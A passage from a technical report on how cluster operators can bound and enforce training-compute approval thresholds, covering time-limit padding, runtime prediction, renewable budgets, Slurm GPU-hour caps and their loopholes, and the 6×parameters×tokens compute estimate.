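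Logs only record past usage, so the team has to declare before the job starts which services it will call and roughly how many tokens it expects to use. The service can enforce this by refusing further requests once the job reaches the declared number of tokens. If the data comes from another company's service, the operator may not know the model's size, and the number of tokens on the bill may be the only evidence.

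## How long will the job run?

Once an operator knows the number and type of accelerators a job will hold, the compute ceiling depends on how long the job may hold them. For duration, the submission contains only a time limit, which the user chose. In the example job, the limit is 14 days, although the team expects to finish in 12.

Most users' estimates are much further off. Brown, Gibb and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting batch queue job wait times for informed scheduling*, examined the logs of two British supercomputers. On average, users requested about 8 times as much time as their jobs took on ARCHER2, and about 6 times as much on Cirrus, most commonly because they chose a default value, such as an hour or a day.

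### Why users pad their time limits

A user who requests a short time limit may see the job start sooner, because schedulers fill gaps in the queue with short jobs, a practice called backfilling. But if the job reaches its limit, the scheduler kills it, and the user loses any work since the last checkpoint. Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson, in *Backfilling Using System-Generated Predictions Rather Than User Runtime Estimates*, suggest that users care more about avoiding this loss than about starting earlier, which gives them reason to request extra time. They also cite evidence that users are confident in their estimates and probably couldn't give much better ones if asked.

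Users mostly choose round numbers for their time limits. *Modeling user runtime estimates* (2006) found that 20 values accounted for about 90% of jobs in older supercomputer logs. A reviewer may therefore learn little from a limit of exactly 14 days, except that the user thought two weeks would be enough.

An operator can't correct for padding with a standard discount, because the amount of padding varies too much. *SafeWall* (Xu, Papka and Lan, 2026) reports that the median job used 36.5% of its requested time on Theta, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory in the US, but only 3.5% on MetaCentrum, the Czech national computing grid. Dividing the example job's limit by 8, the average for ARCHER2, would give 42 hours and lower the ceiling to 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The job would pass easily, but it would run almost seven times as long as the operator assumed.

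Padding the requested time raises the compute ceiling and causes needless reviews. An approval threshold gives users a new reason to pad less. If the example team requested 11 days instead of 14, the job's ceiling in BF16 would be 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, just below the threshold, but the scheduler would kill the job with about 8% of the training left. The operator need not treat the shorter request as evasion if resuming the job counts as asking for more time, because the limit then restricts the job.

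### Predicting run times from past jobs

An operator could try to predict the run time instead of relying on the user's limit. Supercomputer users tend to repeat similar work, so even a crude method helps. Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson predicted that each job would take as long as the average run time of the same user's last two jobs, and tested this on four logs from 1996 to 2003. They measured accuracy by dividing the shorter of the predicted and actual times by the longer. The users' limits scored between 31% and 47% on average, and the predictions scored about 60%.

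But predictions are often too short, and a scheduler that used them as time limits would kill many jobs. SafeWall, the method that Xu and colleagues developed, adds a safety buffer in three steps:

1. A model made of many decision trees predicts the job's run time from information the scheduler already has, such as how long the user's recent jobs ran and how much of their limits they used.
2. SafeWall compares the model's predictions for past jobs with their actual run times and picks out the jobs for which the prediction was too short. It calculates the buffer that would have covered 90% of these shortfalls, once for all users together and once for each user.
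3. SafeWall adds a weighted average of the general buffer and the user's own buffer to the new prediction.

The weights depend on how much evidence there is about the user. If the model has predicted too short a time for *n* of the user's past jobs, then:

buffer = (n × user's own buffer + 10 × general buffer) / (n + 10)

Suppose the general buffer is 30 minutes and a user's own buffer is 90 minutes. With 10 such jobs on record, the user gets a buffer of 60 minutes, and with 40, the buffer rises to 78 minutes. The formula stops a few unusual jobs from producing an extreme buffer for a new user. When there is too little history to make a prediction, as happened for about 15% of the Theta jobs, SafeWall keeps the limit the user requested.

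Xu and colleagues tested the method on logs from five systems: Theta, MetaCentrum, Cori (a former NERSC supercomputer), KIT-FH2 (a German university cluster) and CERIT-SC (a small Czech cluster that runs Kubernetes). They fitted the model and buffers to the first 80% of each log and tested them on the rest. Accuracy means the same here as in the older study.

| Log | Jobs in log | Predictions too short, without buffer | With buffer | Accuracy, without buffer | With buffer |
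|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 540,000 | 47.8% | 4.3% | 97.2% | 90.3% |
| Cori | 2.5 million | 47.9% | 5.1% | 93.5% | 83.2% |
| KIT-FH2 | 114,000 | 49.2% | 6.8% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| MetaCentrum | 10.1 million | 48.2% | 4.9% | 84.0% | 68.6% |
| CERIT-SC | 64,000 | 49.1% | 5.0% | 92.1% | 83.0% |

Without a buffer, almost half of the predictions were too short, because the model's training penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally. A buffer that covers 90% of the shortfalls should leave about 5% of jobs at risk, and the actual share was close to that. The buffer also adds slack, which is time that the scheduler reserves but the job doesn't use, and accuracy fell by 7 to 15 percentage points.

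These results are less impressive than they look. On Theta, adding 30 seconds to every prediction reduced the share that were too short from 48% to 7%, so most of the shortfalls were under half a minute. SafeWall's more elaborate buffer improved on that 7% by less than three percentage points.

*Evaluating Runtime Prediction and Conservative Walltime Policies in HPC Systems* (Romero-Ugalde, Faqir-Rhazoui and colleagues, 2026) covers 35 million jobs from two supercomputers, Fugaku in Japan and Eagle in the United States. Using the study's best predictions directly as time limits would have killed 41% of jobs on Fugaku and 32% on Eagle. Even with every prediction multiplied by 1.5, the limits would have killed about 20% of jobs on each system.

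A method called SAFE changes a job's time limit only when the user seems to have asked for far too much. It halves the limit if the predicted run time is less than a tenth of the requested time. For jobs unlike any in the previous month's records, it first multiplies the prediction by 1.5. SAFE closed 20% of the total gap between requested and actual time on Fugaku and 26% on Eagle. It would have killed 0.9% of jobs on Fugaku and 0.6% on Eagle.

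SAFE kills far fewer jobs than SafeWall would, but it leaves most of the padding in place. One advantage for an approval check is that SAFE never extends a limit, so a bad prediction can't raise the ceiling. It would halve the example job's limit only if it predicted a run time of less than 34 hours. If that prediction were badly wrong, the scheduler would kill the job after seven days, by which point it could have used at most 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The team would lose time, but the job could not cross the threshold.

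The risk is different if the operator calculates the job's compute from a predicted run time but leaves the user's longer time limit in force. If the prediction is too short, the job can run past it and cross the approval threshold without having been flagged.

### Do the predictions work for large training jobs?

A low error rate across all jobs is weak evidence of accuracy on the few that could cross a threshold. The largest jobs on Theta made up about 0.5% of submissions but used about 15% of the computing time. If SafeWall had underestimated every one of them, its overall error rate would have risen by at most about half a percentage point.

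GPU use can be even more lopsided on AI clusters. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster of 800 H100s that a single project used to develop medical language models. Jobs on 17 or more nodes (at least 136 GPUs) were 3.3% of all jobs but took 73.3% of the GPU time.

Large training jobs also tend to be new. A company may train a 70-billion-parameter model only a few times, with changes to the code and data each time, so there may be no close match in its records. Romero-Ugalde's team found that their average error on Fugaku was 88 minutes for all jobs, but 49 minutes for those that matched a job in the recent records. On Eagle, the figures were 99 and 42 minutes. SafeWall's average error on Theta was 57 seconds before buffering, perhaps partly because Xu and colleagues left out jobs whose users had too little history.

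Theta's jobs were also short. Half finished within about 18 minutes, and even the largest ran for no more than about 31 hours. A model made of decision trees can't predict much beyond the range of its training data, so one trained on Theta's log would have no basis for predicting a 12-day job. AI training can take longer still. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first phase of training a 32-billion-parameter model took about 9.5 days on 512 H100s and then 35 days on 1,024, including time lost to crashes.

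Long jobs also leave misleading records, because a job that reaches its time limit is logged with the time it ran, which may be much less than the time it needed. Xu and colleagues warn that buffers based on such records may be too small. This problem could be common among large training runs, because a run that saves checkpoints can hit the limit repeatedly and continue in a new job each time.

Some researchers have tested predictions on AI jobs directly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models*, argue that multiplying the time per training step by the planned number of steps is unreliable because up to half of the jobs on production clusters end early. Their system, SchedMate, uses a language model to extract details such as the model, the dataset and the number of steps from a job's source code. It then finds similar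 jobs in the cluster's history and averages their run times.

Wang and colleagues tested SchedMate on 500 jobs that trained language models with 7 billion to 100 billion parameters, so this is the closest evidence to the example job. 85.7% of SchedMate's estimates were off by less than the job's actual run time, compared with 27.7% for an earlier predictor that relied on details such as the user and job name.

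That is a large improvement, but an error below 100% is a very weak standard. For a job that runs for 12 days, any prediction between zero and 24 days would meet it. Wang and colleagues also note that many of the errors were close to 100%. All 500 jobs used the same codebase, which probably made similar jobs easier to find. Reading the code took about 9 seconds per job on average, which is too slow for Slurm's submission plugin.

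Predictions are better when the amount of work is fixed and the job runs to the end. *How Long Will My Language Model Run?* (Molakalapalli, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compiles measurements from several hundred small training jobs, each on a single GPU. Each predictor received the model, hardware, batch size and number of steps or passes through the data. On 121 jobs with custom training code, simple linear regression was off by 31% on average, and 92% of its predictions were within a factor of two. Claude Opus 5.5, working from the description alone, was off by 27%. The small open model Qwen3.5-9B was off by 505%, so an operator shouldn't assume that every language model is accurate enough.

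These jobs had already finished, and none used more than one GPU. The results suggest that a complete configuration can be used to predict how long a small, fixed amount of work will take. They don't show how well anyone can predict the length of a two-week job on 1,024 GPUs, or when a team will decide to stop.

### Runs with no planned end

Many large runs end when someone watching the results decides to stop them. Konishi and colleagues found that jobs that users cancelled took 73.5% of the GPU time on SAKURAONE. Failed jobs made up 16.9% of all jobs but took only 0.3% of the GPU time, so most of them must have failed early.

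The researchers attribute the cancellations to the difficulty of knowing the best number of steps for a large model in advance. Staff therefore set a high maximum, watch measures such as the model's error on test data, and stop the job when it has stopped improving or seems unproductive. They also cancelled some jobs after hardware faults. The log covers only one project, but Wang and colleagues report a similar pattern on three other clusters, at Microsoft, SenseTime and a Chinese AI laboratory, where jobs that ran to completion used only about 20% to 50% of the resources.

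The open-ended jobs on SAKURAONE could be long. Of the jobs that ran on 17 to 32 nodes, 13.6% lasted more than a week. Most of these came from the phase in which the project continued training two existing models with about 70 billion parameters each. At the BF16 peak rate, a job on 32 of these nodes could perform at most 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP in a week and would take about 46 days to reach the example threshold.

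The declared configuration is a poor guide to how long a job will run if the maximum number of steps is set high. Suppose the example team expected to stop at about 1 trillion tokens but set the maximum at 3 trillion to be safe. An estimate based on the maximum would be 1.26 × 10^24 FLOP, which is three times the expected amount and above the threshold. An estimate based on the expected stopping point would be below the threshold, but the team could keep training if the model was still improving, and at the planned speed the run would cross the threshold on its 29th day.

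#### Training methods that don't need an end date

Until recently, most language model runs had a planned length for a technical reason. Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps, and the learning rate controls their size. *Anytime Pretraining* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard approach as cosine decay, which lowers the learning rate along a smooth curve until the run ends. The team has to choose the run's length in advance because the curve depends on it. If the team stops early, the learning rate is still too high, and the model is worse than one trained on a schedule designed for the shorter run.

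A newer method, warmup-stable-decay, lets the team put off most of this decision. The learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run, and falls only at the end, typically over the last 10% of training. The team can train at the constant rate for as long as it likes. When it wants a finished model, it saves a checkpoint and lowers the rate from there. To train further later, it can return to that checkpoint and continue at the constant rate, but it then has to repeat the final phase.

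The length of the run still matters somewhat. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) includes tests of this method on a model with 125 million parameters. The best constant learning rate depended on the length of the run, so a rate that suited a short run was no longer the best if the team extended it. At both lengths tested, the method also performed slightly worse than a well-tuned cosine schedule.

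Meterez and colleagues went further and removed the final phase. They kept the learning rate constant, or lowered it gradually on a schedule that didn't depend on the end date, and used a running average of the model's recent parameters as the finished model. They trained 150-million-parameter models on up to 32 times the amount of data usually considered most efficient for that size, and 300-million-parameter models on up to 16 times. At almost every point they checked, a single run was about as good as a separate cosine run tuned to end there. These models are hundreds of times smaller than the example model, so the method may not work as well at the larger scale. If it does, teams will have less reason to decide in advance when a run will end.

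An operator can treat a cosine schedule in the configuration file as some evidence that the team has planned an end to training, although the team could still raise the learning rate again after the schedule ends and continue. A constant learning rate suggests that the team may not have decided when to stop.

#### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is even harder to plan. The model can keep generating new attempts at its tasks, so the size of the dataset doesn't determine the length of the run, and teams often continue as long as scores improve.

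Ettinger and colleagues report that about 56 days passed between the start of Olmo 3's training and the evaluation of its first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. About nine of those days went to the stages after pre-training, which the team ran several times with different settings. The team then extended the reinforcement learning, which improved the results, and released the new version as Olmo 3.1 Think. An estimate based on the original run would have missed this extra training.

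When a team plans to stop a job based on its results, the length of the run depends on measurements that don't exist at submission. The employee who submits the job can honestly say that nobody knows how long it will take, and more data about past jobs wouldn't solve this problem.

### Limits that the team has to renew

A prediction helps the operator decide what to expect, but only an enforced limit restricts the job. Tsafrir and colleagues' scheduler used predictions to plan the queue and killed a job only when it reached the user's own limit. If a job outlasted its prediction, the scheduler replaced the prediction with a longer one and let the job continue. An approval check can likewise calculate the compute ceiling from the time limit and use predictions only to judge how likely the job is to come near it.

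In the four older logs, between 1.7% and 9.9% of jobs ran past their time limits. Most overran by less than a minute, probably because the scheduler needed time to kill them. An extra minute makes no practical difference to a 14-day job. A few jobs ran much longer for unknown reasons, so the operator should set an alert for any job that runs well past its limit.

An open-ended run has a compute ceiling only if the team gets a finite budget and must ask for more. The check should therefore reject requests for unlimited time and apply to every extension of a running job.

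Suppose that the example team wants to train on its 1,024 H100s until the model stops improving. The operator could handle the run like this:

1. The team gets 10 days. The ceiling is 8.75 × 10^23 FLOP in BF16, which is below the threshold, so the job can start without approval.
2. Before the 10 days are up, the team asks for another 10. The ceiling for the whole run would now be 1.75 × 10^24 FLOP, so the extension needs approval.
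3. A reviewer looks at the results so far and either refuses or approves a new total, such as 2 × 10^24 FLOP.
4. If the team wants to go beyond that total, it has to ask again.

If the job might use FP8, the first budget has to be half as long. The approval in the third step must also be for a finite amount, because one unlimited approval would make the job open-ended again.

This arrangement postpones the decision until the reviewer has more to go on than the team's guess at submission. After 10 days, the reviewer can see how fast the job has run, whether the model is still improving, and what the team hopes to gain from more training.

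If the budget is too short, the team will often have to apply for renewals, though the operator can avoid some applications by granting renewals automatically while the run's total ceiling stays below the threshold. But the first budget can't be longer than 11.4 days for this job in BF16 without crossing the threshold.

Waiting for an answer is expensive if the GPUs stand idle. At the rental price of $1.80 per GPU-hour that Heim and Koessler assume, 1,024 H100s cost about $44,000 a day. The team should apply several days before the budget runs out, and the company should set a deadline for the reviewer's reply. If the reviewer hasn't replied when the budget runs out, the job should save a checkpoint and release its GPUs to other users.

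With a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the team could start lowering the learning rate on the ninth day and have a finished model by the tenth, so a refusal need not waste the work. If the reviewer then approves the extension, the team can go back to the ninth-day checkpoint and continue at the constant rate, though it would have to repeat about a day of training later.

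## What does a cap on GPU-hours guarantee?

A job's GPU count multiplied by its time limit gives the most GPU-hours it can use, and multiplying that by the chip's peak rate gives the most operations it can perform. An operator can therefore convert the approval threshold into a cap on GPU-hours, which the scheduler can enforce without any information about the model. A correctly calculated cap guarantees that no single job below it crosses the threshold through work on its own GPUs. But a job above the cap may still be far below the threshold, as the example job would be.

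### From the threshold to a cap

The example job's compute ceiling of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP in BF16, or 2.5 × 10^24 in FP8, comes from multiplying its GPUs, its time limit in seconds and the chip's peak rate. Both figures are above the threshold, so the job needs approval. The same arithmetic in reverse gives the cap:

cap in GPU-hours = threshold ÷ (peak rate × 3,600 seconds)

*FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, a guide to compute accounting, calculates that one H100 performs 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour at its BF16 peak. At that rate, a job reaches the threshold after about 281,000 GPU-hours. At the FP8 peak, it takes half as many, while an operator who assumes that every job runs at 40% of the BF16 peak would calculate 2.5 times as many.

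| Speed assumed | Cap in GPU-hours | Time allowed on 1,024 H100s | Most a job at the cap could do in BF16 | Most it could do in FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 peak | 140,000 | 5.7 days | 5.0 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| BF16 peak | 281,000 | 11.4 days | 1.0 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| 40% of BF16 peak | 702,000 | 28.6 days | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^24 |

Only the cap of 140,000 GPU-hours keeps a job under the threshold whatever the training code does. Under the cap of 281,000, a BF16 job can't cross the threshold, but an FP8 job would if it averaged more than half of the FP8 peak. Utilization that high is within the usual range for language models, so an operator can't dismiss the possibility.

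The cap of 702,000 GPU-hours keeps a job under the threshold only if the forecast of its utilization holds. A BF16 job that used all its hours would cross the threshold at slightly over 40% of the BF16 peak, and an FP8 job would cross it at just over 20% of the FP8 peak, which is the bottom of the usual range.

The stricter caps hold back a lot of harmless work. A BF16 job running at 40% utilization reaches the 140,000 GPU-hour cap after 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. It reaches the 281,000 GPU-hour cap at two fifths of the threshold.

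The example job needs about 295,000 GPU-hours, or 12 days, so it slightly exceeds even the BF16 cap, which allows 11.4 days. Using half as many GPUs for twice as long wouldn't help, because the GPU-hours would be about the same, but raising utilization from 40% to 42% would bring the job under the cap. The model and the amount of training would be the same at either utilization, and total compute would be less than half the threshold. Whether the job gets a review therefore depends on how well the team has tuned its code.

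Operators should round caps down. The exact cap for BF16 is 280,867 GPU-hours, and rounding it up to 281,000 would let a job exceed the threshold by about 0.05%.

### When the ceiling is a true upper bound

The guarantee fails if a job can compute on GPUs outside its allocation, run past its time limit, or calculate faster than the assumed peak rate. Device isolation keeps a job on its allocated GPUs, provided the operator has turned it on and checks any increase in the job's size.

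#### The time limit has to end the job

By default, Slurm treats the time limit as hard. SchedMD's *slurm.conf*, the reference page for Slurm's main configuration file, describes a setting called OverTimeLimit that lets any job run past its limit by a set number of minutes, up to about 45 days. It also accepts the value "UNLIMITED". An operator who calculates ceilings from time limits should leave the setting at zero, the default, or add the extra minutes to every job's limit.

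When a job reaches its limit, Slurm signals its processes to stop and, 30 seconds later by default, kills any that are still running. Small overruns are therefore normal, and they are harmless in a two-week job. In SchedMD's support ticket *CPU Utilization for Time Out Jobs* (2022), a test job with a one-minute limit ran for 73 seconds. Processes on a faulty node can last longer. In another SchedMD ticket, *Job not ending with signals*, Slurm stopped trying to kill a process about a minute after the first attempt. SchedMD's engineer explains that Slurm then takes the node out of service.

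Requeuing is a much larger gap. If a node fails, Slurm can requeue and restart the job, and the default configuration allows this. SchedMD explains that the batch script then runs from the beginning under the same job ID. The time limit also restarts. Suppose the example team requests 11 days, which gives a BF16 ceiling just below the threshold, and a node fails on day 10. The restarted job can load the latest checkpoint and train for another 11 days. Its real ceiling is 21 days, or 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, although the scheduler's records show one job with an 11-day limit.

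An operator can turn requeuing off by default, but users can turn it back on for their own jobs. A submission plugin could remove that option from large jobs. The team would then have to submit a new job after a failure, and the check could count the time already used.

#### The peak rate has to be the right one

NVIDIA advertises the H100 at 1,979 TFLOP/s in BF16 and 3,958 in FP8, twice the rates in the example. According to a footnote in NVIDIA's data sheet, these rates are with sparsity and are half as high without it. With sparsity, the chip skips multiplications by zero when the zeros in a model follow a set pattern, and the advertised rates include the skipped operations.

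The dense rates are therefore right for a company that counts only operations its chips perform. If the company also counts skipped operations, it has to use the higher rates, which raise the example job's ceiling to 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP and lower the safe cap to about 70,000 GPU-hours.

The two kinds of rate are easy to confuse. If an operator mistakes an advertised rate for a dense one, the cap will be half as large as it should be and cause needless reviews. Halving a rate that was already dense makes the cap twice as large as it should be, so jobs can cross the threshold unnoticed.

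California's law counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones. The H100's peak rate for 8-bit integers is the same as for FP8, so the cap of 140,000 GPU-hours guarantees the same limit on total operations if a team switches to integer arithmetic.

The name "H100" covers more than one product. The example uses the SXM version. The H100 NVL, which fits a standard expansion slot, is about 16% slower, so its BF16 cap is higher, at about 332,000 GPU-hours. If an operator applied that cap to the SXM, a job could reach 1.18 × 10^24 FLOP without needing approval.

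The differences between generations are larger. An A100 has a BF16 peak of 312 TFLOP/s, so the cap for a cluster of A100s is about 890,000 GPU-hours. If the company replaced them with H100s without changing the cap, a BF16 job could perform 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the threshold, and still pass. The operator should recalculate the cap before putting a new type of chip into service, and check whether the new chip supports a faster number format than the old one.

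### How Slurm applies the cap

Slurm's MaxWallDurationPerJob setting can limit a job's duration. The University of Manchester's *Short Jobs and Time Limits (Slurm)* gives a maximum of four days for GPU jobs on its cluster, and staff there can't extend a job after submission. Under that rule, a job on 1,024 H100s would have an FP8 ceiling of 7.0 × 10^23 FLOP, and a job would need at least 1,463 H100s to cross the threshold. But the example team would split its 12-day run into several jobs, each of which would pass. A short maximum is also a nuisance for small jobs that need a long time, even though eight H100s would take two years to reach the cap of 140,000 GPU-hours.

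MaxTRESMinsPerJob is a better fit because it limits the number of GPUs multiplied by the minutes the job holds them. A cap of 140,000 GPU-hours becomes 8.4 million GPU-minutes, and users can use more GPUs for less time or fewer for longer. In *Setting QoS with slurm 24.05.7*, a discussion on the Slurm users' mailing list, Begou (2025) gives the example of a limit that allows a job to use the whole cluster for 6 hours or half of it for 12. Begou wanted to stop one user from running two of the half-cluster jobs at the same time, which requires a budget for the whole group of jobs as well as a limit on each one.

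On a cluster with several types of GPU, a single cap in GPU-minutes has to be low enough for the fastest type. Alternatively, if each partition contains only one type of GPU, the operator can use Slurm's billing weights to count an A100 as 1 and an H100 as 3.17, the ratio of their peak BF16 throughput, and cap each job's weighted minutes. However, many sites already use these weights to charge users or set queue priorities, and may not be free to change them.

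#### The "safe" setting

When Slurm's "safe" setting is on, according to SchedMD, Slurm starts a job only if the job can run to the end of its time limit without exceeding the cap. Slurm then never kills the job for reaching the cap, even if an administrator lowers the cap while the job is running. When "safe" is off, Slurm starts a job even if running to its time limit would exceed the cap, and kills the job if it reaches the cap.

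With the BF16 cap and "safe" on, the example job doesn't start, because its request for 344,064 GPU-hours exceeds the cap. The team has to get approval or shorten the request to 11.4 days. With "safe" off, the job starts, trains for 11.4 days, and is stopped with about 5% of the training left.

The two modes give nearly the same upper bound, but "safe" can hold jobs whose users requested more time than they need. For example, it would hold a job that requests 14 days on 1,024 GPUs but needs only ten, triggering an unnecessary review. Turning "safe" off would let that job run uninterrupted and could avoid many such reviews, since most users request far more time than they use.

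The drawback is that the cap stops some jobs before they finish. A user can ask Slurm to send a job a warning signal up to 18 hours before its time limit, so that the program can save a checkpoint. Slurm times the warning by the job's own limit, so a job that reaches the cap earlier won't get it in time. The team would lose any training since the last regular checkpoint.

For an approval rule, "safe" is the better choice. The rule is supposed to make someone decide before a large job starts, and with "safe" off, an employee could use the full 281,000 GPU-hours on a job that was clearly over the cap from the beginning. Once "safe" is on, the time limit is the only thing that stops the job, so if OverTimeLimit is "UNLIMITED", a job can pass the check with an 11-day limit and run for months.

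Operators should test whether their own cluster blocks a job that asks for more than the limit or cancels it partway, because administrators disagree about what Slurm does. In *Terminating Jobs based on GrpTRESMins* (Nielsen, 2023), an exchange on the same mailing list about a limit shared by a group of jobs, one administrator reported that a test job had started and that Slurm had canceled it when it crossed the limit. Nielsen replied that a job asking for more than the limit shouldn't have been able to start. The administrator also found that Slurm updated its usage figures about every five minutes. A delay of that length would add at most 6 × 10^20 FLOP in FP8 to the example job, or 0.06% of the threshold.

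#### Settings that can disable the cap

Slurm enforces these limits only if an administrator turns enforcement on. Turning on "safe" also turns on the limits it depends on.

One limit can also override another. Administrators can set limits on a user, an account, a partition or a quality of service (QOS), which is a named set of limits and priorities that a job can request. Slurm checks these in a fixed order, with the QOS before the user, and for most limits applies the first value it finds. If an administrator caps every user at 8.4 million GPU-minutes but a QOS has a higher cap, jobs under that QOS get the higher cap.

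A QOS can also have a usage factor, which changes how fast its jobs use up their allowance. At a factor of 0.5, every minute counts as half a minute. A site might do this to encourage people to run low-priority jobs overnight, but with "safe" off, it would also let those jobs run for twice as many GPU-hours before Slurm killed them. Any QOS open to training jobs should have a factor of at least 1.

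With "safe" on, a job with no time limit never starts under a cap on processor-minutes. Wickberg, a Slurm developer, explains in a note on a code change that if neither the user nor the partition sets a time limit, Slurm treats the limit as a very large number. Multiplied by the number of processors, it exceeds any cap. Rejecting the submission, as Manchester does, is kinder, because the user may otherwise wait a long time before finding out why the job hasn't started.

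### Refusing a job or leaving it in the queue

When a job exceeds the cap, Slurm can either refuse the submission or accept it and leave it pending in the queue. The documentation for "safe" covers only whether a job may start. "Safe" won't prevent anyone from submitting a job, as Mevik (2019) told another administrator on the mailing list in *Checking RawUsage against GrpTRESMins*.

By default, a job that breaks a QOS limit stays pending. The operator can refuse it instead by adding the DenyOnLimit flag, described in SchedMD's *Quality of Service (QOS)*. In a support ticket from SchedMD (2021), an engineer demonstrated the difference using a QOS that required at least one GPU. A job that asked for no GPU sat in the queue without the flag, but the same command failed immediately with an error message when the flag was set.

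The DenyOnLimit flag applies the ceiling calculation almost exactly. *If DenyOnLimit is set in QOS, reject the job submission* (Read, 2013) changed Slurm's code to refuse any job whose number of processors multiplied by its time limit exceeds the cap on processor-minutes. This check omits only the peak rate, which the operator has already used to calculate the cap.

Other limits work differently by default. Slurm refuses a job that exceeds a user's maximum duration, but accepts one that exceeds the partition's maximum and leaves it pending, possibly forever.

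Leaving a job pending suits a review that needs no more information, since the employee doesn't have to resubmit the job. But the employee may not realize that anyone has to act. Slurm displays a reason for the delay, which SchedMD's *Job Reason Codes* lists as QOSMaxGRESMinutesPerJob, but few people would read that as a request for approval. If an administrator raises the cap to let one approved job through, every other pending job that fits under the new cap can also start, even without a review.

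Refusal avoids both problems. A submission plugin can refuse the job with a message that explains the rule and says where to apply, and the employee can then supply a model configuration along with the application. After approval, an administrator could proceed as follows:

1. Create a QOS with a cap equal to the approved amount, such as 344,064 GPU-hours for the example job.
2. Limit it to one running or pending job per user.
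3. Grant it to the employee, who submits the job again under that QOS.
4. Withdraw it when the job ends.

Slurm grants a QOS to a user, not to a particular job. Until the administrator withdraws it, the employee could run one large job after another or use the approval for a different model.

### Which jobs the cap can clear

The main advantage of a GPU-hour cap is that it doesn't rely on the employee's description of the job. The ceiling stays the same if an employee understates the model's size or leaves out half of the training data. It also holds if the team adds recomputation, switches to FP8 or changes the model after submission, as long as the operator used the FP8 cap.

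Most jobs would stay well under the cap of 140,000 GPU-hours. On SAKURAONE, few jobs used more than 16 nodes. A job on 32 nodes, or 256 GPUs, would need almost 23 days to reach the cap, and a job on all 800 GPUs would need more than a week. On a cluster of that size, the scheduler could clear nearly every job without needing a model configuration.

The cap is much less useful for large jobs. With the FP8 cap, every BF16 job that runs at 40% utilization and performs more than 2 × 10^23 FLOP needs a review, although the threshold is five times that amount. If the team requests twice as much time as the job needs, reviews start at 10^23 FLOP. The cap also holds up large jobs that aren't training.

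A company that trains only a few large models a year can review all of them, so a cap on GPU-hours may be enough. Reviewing every model would overwhelm the reviewers at a company that trains several a week, so that company needs to know more about a job than the number of GPU-hours requested.

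## How is compute estimated from a model configuration?

A company can avoid many of the needless reviews that a GPU-hour cap causes if it knows what model a job will train. The model's configuration, a file of settings that the training program reads when it starts, usually gives the model's dimensions and the amount of training. For a dense language model, a simple formula turns these into an estimate of compute:

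compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For the example job, this comes to 6 × 70 billion × 1 trillion, or 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which the team expects to take 12 days. The estimate is 42% of the approval threshold, so an operator who trusts the configuration can let the job start, even though its request exceeds the GPU-hour cap.

### Where the six comes from

Almost all language models are transformers, a type of neural network whose parameters are mostly entries in large matrices. In the forward pass, the model performs two operations per parameter for each token. It multiplies the parameter by a number that represents part of the token, then adds the product to a running sum.

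The backward pass takes about four floating-point operations per parameter per token. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that each layer needs two calculations, each about as large as its forward pass: one to determine how to adjust the layer's own parameters, and one to pass the error back to the layer before it. Updating the parameters afterward adds very little compute because it happens only once per batch of tokens.

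People disagree slightly about which parameters to count. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) uses the rule of six operations per parameter per token but leaves out the embedding table. This table converts each token into a list of numbers by looking up a row, which takes no arithmetic. The output layer, which turns the model's final result into a prediction, is about as large but does take arithmetic. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) found that omitting the output layer causes a large error for small models. If the example model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and represents each token with 8,192 numbers, each of these two parts has about 1 billion parameters, or 1.5% of the total, so an operator can safely ignore the difference.

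Some software counts a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation because chips perform the pair as a single instruction. Manufacturers count the pair as two operations when they state peak rates, so an estimate that counts it as one is half as large as it should be. A job that needs 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP would then be estimated at 0.95 × 10^24 FLOP and appear to stay below the threshold.

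The token count also has to include repeated passes over the data. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a model with 2.6 billion parameters was trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, or about 10 trillion tokens in total. The formula gives about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Counting the dataset only once would give less than 10^21 FLOP.

### Long contexts

The formula assumes that every token costs the same, whatever text surrounds it. In fact, each layer of a transformer has an attention step, which compares a token with the others in its context (the stretch of text that the model processes together) and combines information from them. The comparisons involve no parameters, so the formula misses them. The missing amount is:

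attention operations per token = 12 × layers × width × context length

Width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token, 8,192 in the example. *CWM* (2025), Meta's report on a code-writing model, derives the same term. For every position in the context, a layer's forward pass takes about two operations per unit of width to compare the tokens and two more to combine them. The backward pass takes about twice as many, or eight, for a total of 12.

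A language model learns to predict the next token, so it may use only earlier tokens. Half of the comparisons between tokens are therefore masked, meaning their results are not used. Efficient code skips most of the masked comparisons, so *CWM* halves the factor from 12 to 6.

Suppose the example model has 80 layers. The attention term then has these effects on the job's total:

| Context length | Added by attention, all positions | Total | Added, without masked positions | Total |
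|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 15% | 4.8 × 10^23 | 8% | 4.5 × 10^23 |
| 32,768 | 61% | 6.8 × 10^23 | 31% | 5.5 × 10^23 |
| 131,072 | 245% | 1.45 × 10^24 | 123% | 9.4 × 10^23 |

At a context of 131,072 tokens, the job exceeds the threshold only if masked positions are counted. Both conventions are in use. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's chips averaged 385 TFLOP/s without masked positions and 432 with them, for the same training at the same speed. The higher count is safer for an approval check, but the operator has to use the same convention for utilization, or the two figures won't match.

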